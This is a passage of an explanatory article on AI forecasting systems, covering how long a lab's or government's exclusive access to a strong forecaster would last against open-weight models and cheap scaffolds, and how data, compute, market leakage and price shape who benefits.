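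Schwarz is cautious about his own company's results too. FutureSearch has made hundreds of trades, but he says its profits still fluctuate wildly because the sample is small. A ranking of shares that the company published in August 2025 looked extremely good ten months later, but he points out that this shows only how well one method worked ten months earlier.

The trading results therefore suggest that AI forecasters are useful, but they don't measure how much better AI forecasts than people do. Someone could also have a large advantage without any public evidence of it. Schwarz thinks that if a hedge fund were making money from superior forecasts, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

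### How long others need to catch up

A specialised forecaster's lead over an ordinary chatbot comes mostly from its scaffold, the program that guides the model's research. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models. The estimate dates from autumn 2025, when the five best bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without their scaffolds. The best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the lead could have ranged from under six months to about a year. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

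Open-weight models are the other main source of competition, because nobody can withdraw them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on an index of general ability, the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap seems to be wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. In August, a British government institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

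Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The larger figure may be the better guide for forecasting, since developers can train a model on public test questions but not on events that haven't happened. An older leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* is consistent with the larger figure. The best closed model listed scored 19.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2 scored 12.5, which is a gap of nearly eight months if scores rise 0.9 points a month. However, an open-weight DeepSeek model came fifth among the 65 bots that Metaculus ran with the same prompt in spring 2026.

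Suppose a company finishes a new system on 1 January 2027 and admits only approved users. The table shows when outsiders would have an equally good system under each estimate.

| What outsiders use | Estimated lag | Exclusive access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1 May 2027 |
| Ordinary chatbot against a specialised forecaster (Astral Codex Ten) | 6 months | 1 July 2027 |
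| Open-weight model, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | July or August 2027 |
| Ordinary chatbot against a specialised forecaster (Metaculus, older estimate) | 9 months | 1 October 2027 |
| Open-weight model, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | September to November 2027 |

Someone with only an open-weight model and no scaffold may have to close both gaps to match a specialised forecaster. That would take 10 months on the lower figures (four plus six) and 19 months on the highest (ten plus nine). A 19-month gap would extend exclusive access to August 2028.

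But scaffolds take little time or money to build. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the summer Metaculus Cup, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring tournament. A good scaffold still needs a good model, though. Metaculus found that clever prompting could not make a weaker model perform as well as the best ones.

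The significance of these dates depends on the restriction's purpose. A restriction meant to stop people from getting a particular dangerous answer stops working once an unrestricted model can give that answer. This has already happened with some hacking tasks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

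If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the holder can renew its lead by upgrading whenever a better system appears. A government that always stayed six months ahead would still have an advantage in 2030. At 0.9 points a month, a six-month lead is about 5 points on Metaculus' scale, roughly the gap Alexander saw in the summer between the best AIs and professional human forecasters. That is useful but not overwhelming, and it will shrink if Reeves is right that everyone is approaching the same limit.

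### What could make a lead last

Data may protect a lead better than the model does. Mantic's AI uses specialist datasets behind paywalls, but a rival can buy access too. Some governments hold information that nobody can buy, such as daily withdrawals from every bank or admissions to every hospital. Schwarz says more than 80% of the work of forecasting is good research and reasoning about the present. If so, a central bank that runs an ordinary AI forecaster on its confidential reports may beat a hedge fund with a better model. The bank could keep that advantage by protecting the reports, without restricting access to the forecaster.

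A large collection of past forecasts could become another kind of private data. FutureSearch is building a system that draws on its past forecasts to make new ones, and has some early signs that this improves accuracy. That would favour companies with many users, because a system reserved for 500 officials would accumulate forecasts much more slowly than one that answers millions of people.

More computing power also helps, up to a point. Metaculus tested eight models with and without extra reasoning, and all eight scored higher with it. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. But adding more bots' forecasts to a combined forecast helped only up to about ten bots, after which accuracy began to fall.

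More computing power also does not correct an assumption that all the forecasts share. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in June, Schwarz used FutureSearch to make 33 linked forecasts of what would happen. Almost all of them assumed that Americans would get the model back before foreigners did, but everyone got it back at the same time.

The companies that train the underlying models probably have the best chance of a lasting lead. Mantic adapts other laboratories' models, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), so it has to wait for access to a new one. The laboratory that trains the model can use it as soon as it works. If the laboratory keeps the model private for three months and open-weight models take another four to catch up, its staff have seven months with a model no outsider can match. Schwarz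 thinks an AI company might use its own forecaster in negotiations with a government, for instance to ask how likely an official is to give way within three days if the company offers a particular concession, though he has no evidence that any company does this.

### What brings a lead to an end

A national restriction does not bind foreign developers. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told the news agency AFP that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems, according to The Straits Times. Suppose the United States reserves its best forecaster for federal agencies, and a Chinese company sells one that is four months behind. American hospitals and businesses would either do without both forecasters or send their questions to China, where the company could read them. Users can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending their questions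 to a developer, but the American review framework does not cover such models.

A holder can also lose its advantage by using it. Goel and colleagues explain that anyone with a better forecast than the market's can profit by trading until the price reflects that forecast. In the example of the 30-cent contract, the AI's purchases raise the price to 40 cents, so everyone who looks at the market can see its forecast. Rival AI forecasters will also pick it up, since many read market prices. The holder can trade slowly to hide its forecast, but then someone else may find the same opportunity first.

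Public bodies also reveal what they expect when they act on a forecast. A health ministry that suddenly orders 2,000 quarantine beds shows its suppliers that it expects an outbreak, even if the forecast itself is secret. A saboteur who asks for the weakest stretch of a levee reveals nothing until the attack. Such leaks therefore reduce a trader's or a ministry's advantage much faster than an attacker's.

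### Price as a restriction

La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises* reports that the strongest AI forecasters cost too much for individuals, so they will stay with professional and business customers for at least the medium term. Veselovsky says hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, and he expects AI to dominate the prediction markets soon and leave little profit for ordinary traders. Mantic has declined to name its customers.

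FutureSearch is an exception, since anyone can use it. Alexander's five-minute question about colds cost him $8, and Schwarz says a typical forecast costs a dollar or two. A panel of human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week. So AI has made good forecasts on single questions available to far more people.

The cost matters much more to someone who needs thousands of answers. A fund that asks one question about each of 500 companies on 250 trading days a year would pay about $190,000 at $1.50 per question. That is about 0.02% of a $1 billion portfolio, but it could be more than a small town's flood office spends on staff. The town's officials answer to voters for how they use a forecast, whereas nobody outside the fund is entitled to know what it asked, even though it answers to a regulator for its trades.

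Restriction by price therefore gives access to almost the opposite group from the one that supporters of accountable access want. This restriction may weaken as companies look for more customers. Preseen chose to sell forecasts instead of running its own investment fund because, Veselovsky says, the market of decision-makers is worth much more than a fund could earn.

A government could cheaply buy answers for poorer public bodies. Giving 1,000 of them 1,000 questions each would cost about $1.5 million a year at FutureSearch's prices. The specialised services that sell to hedge funds probably charge more.
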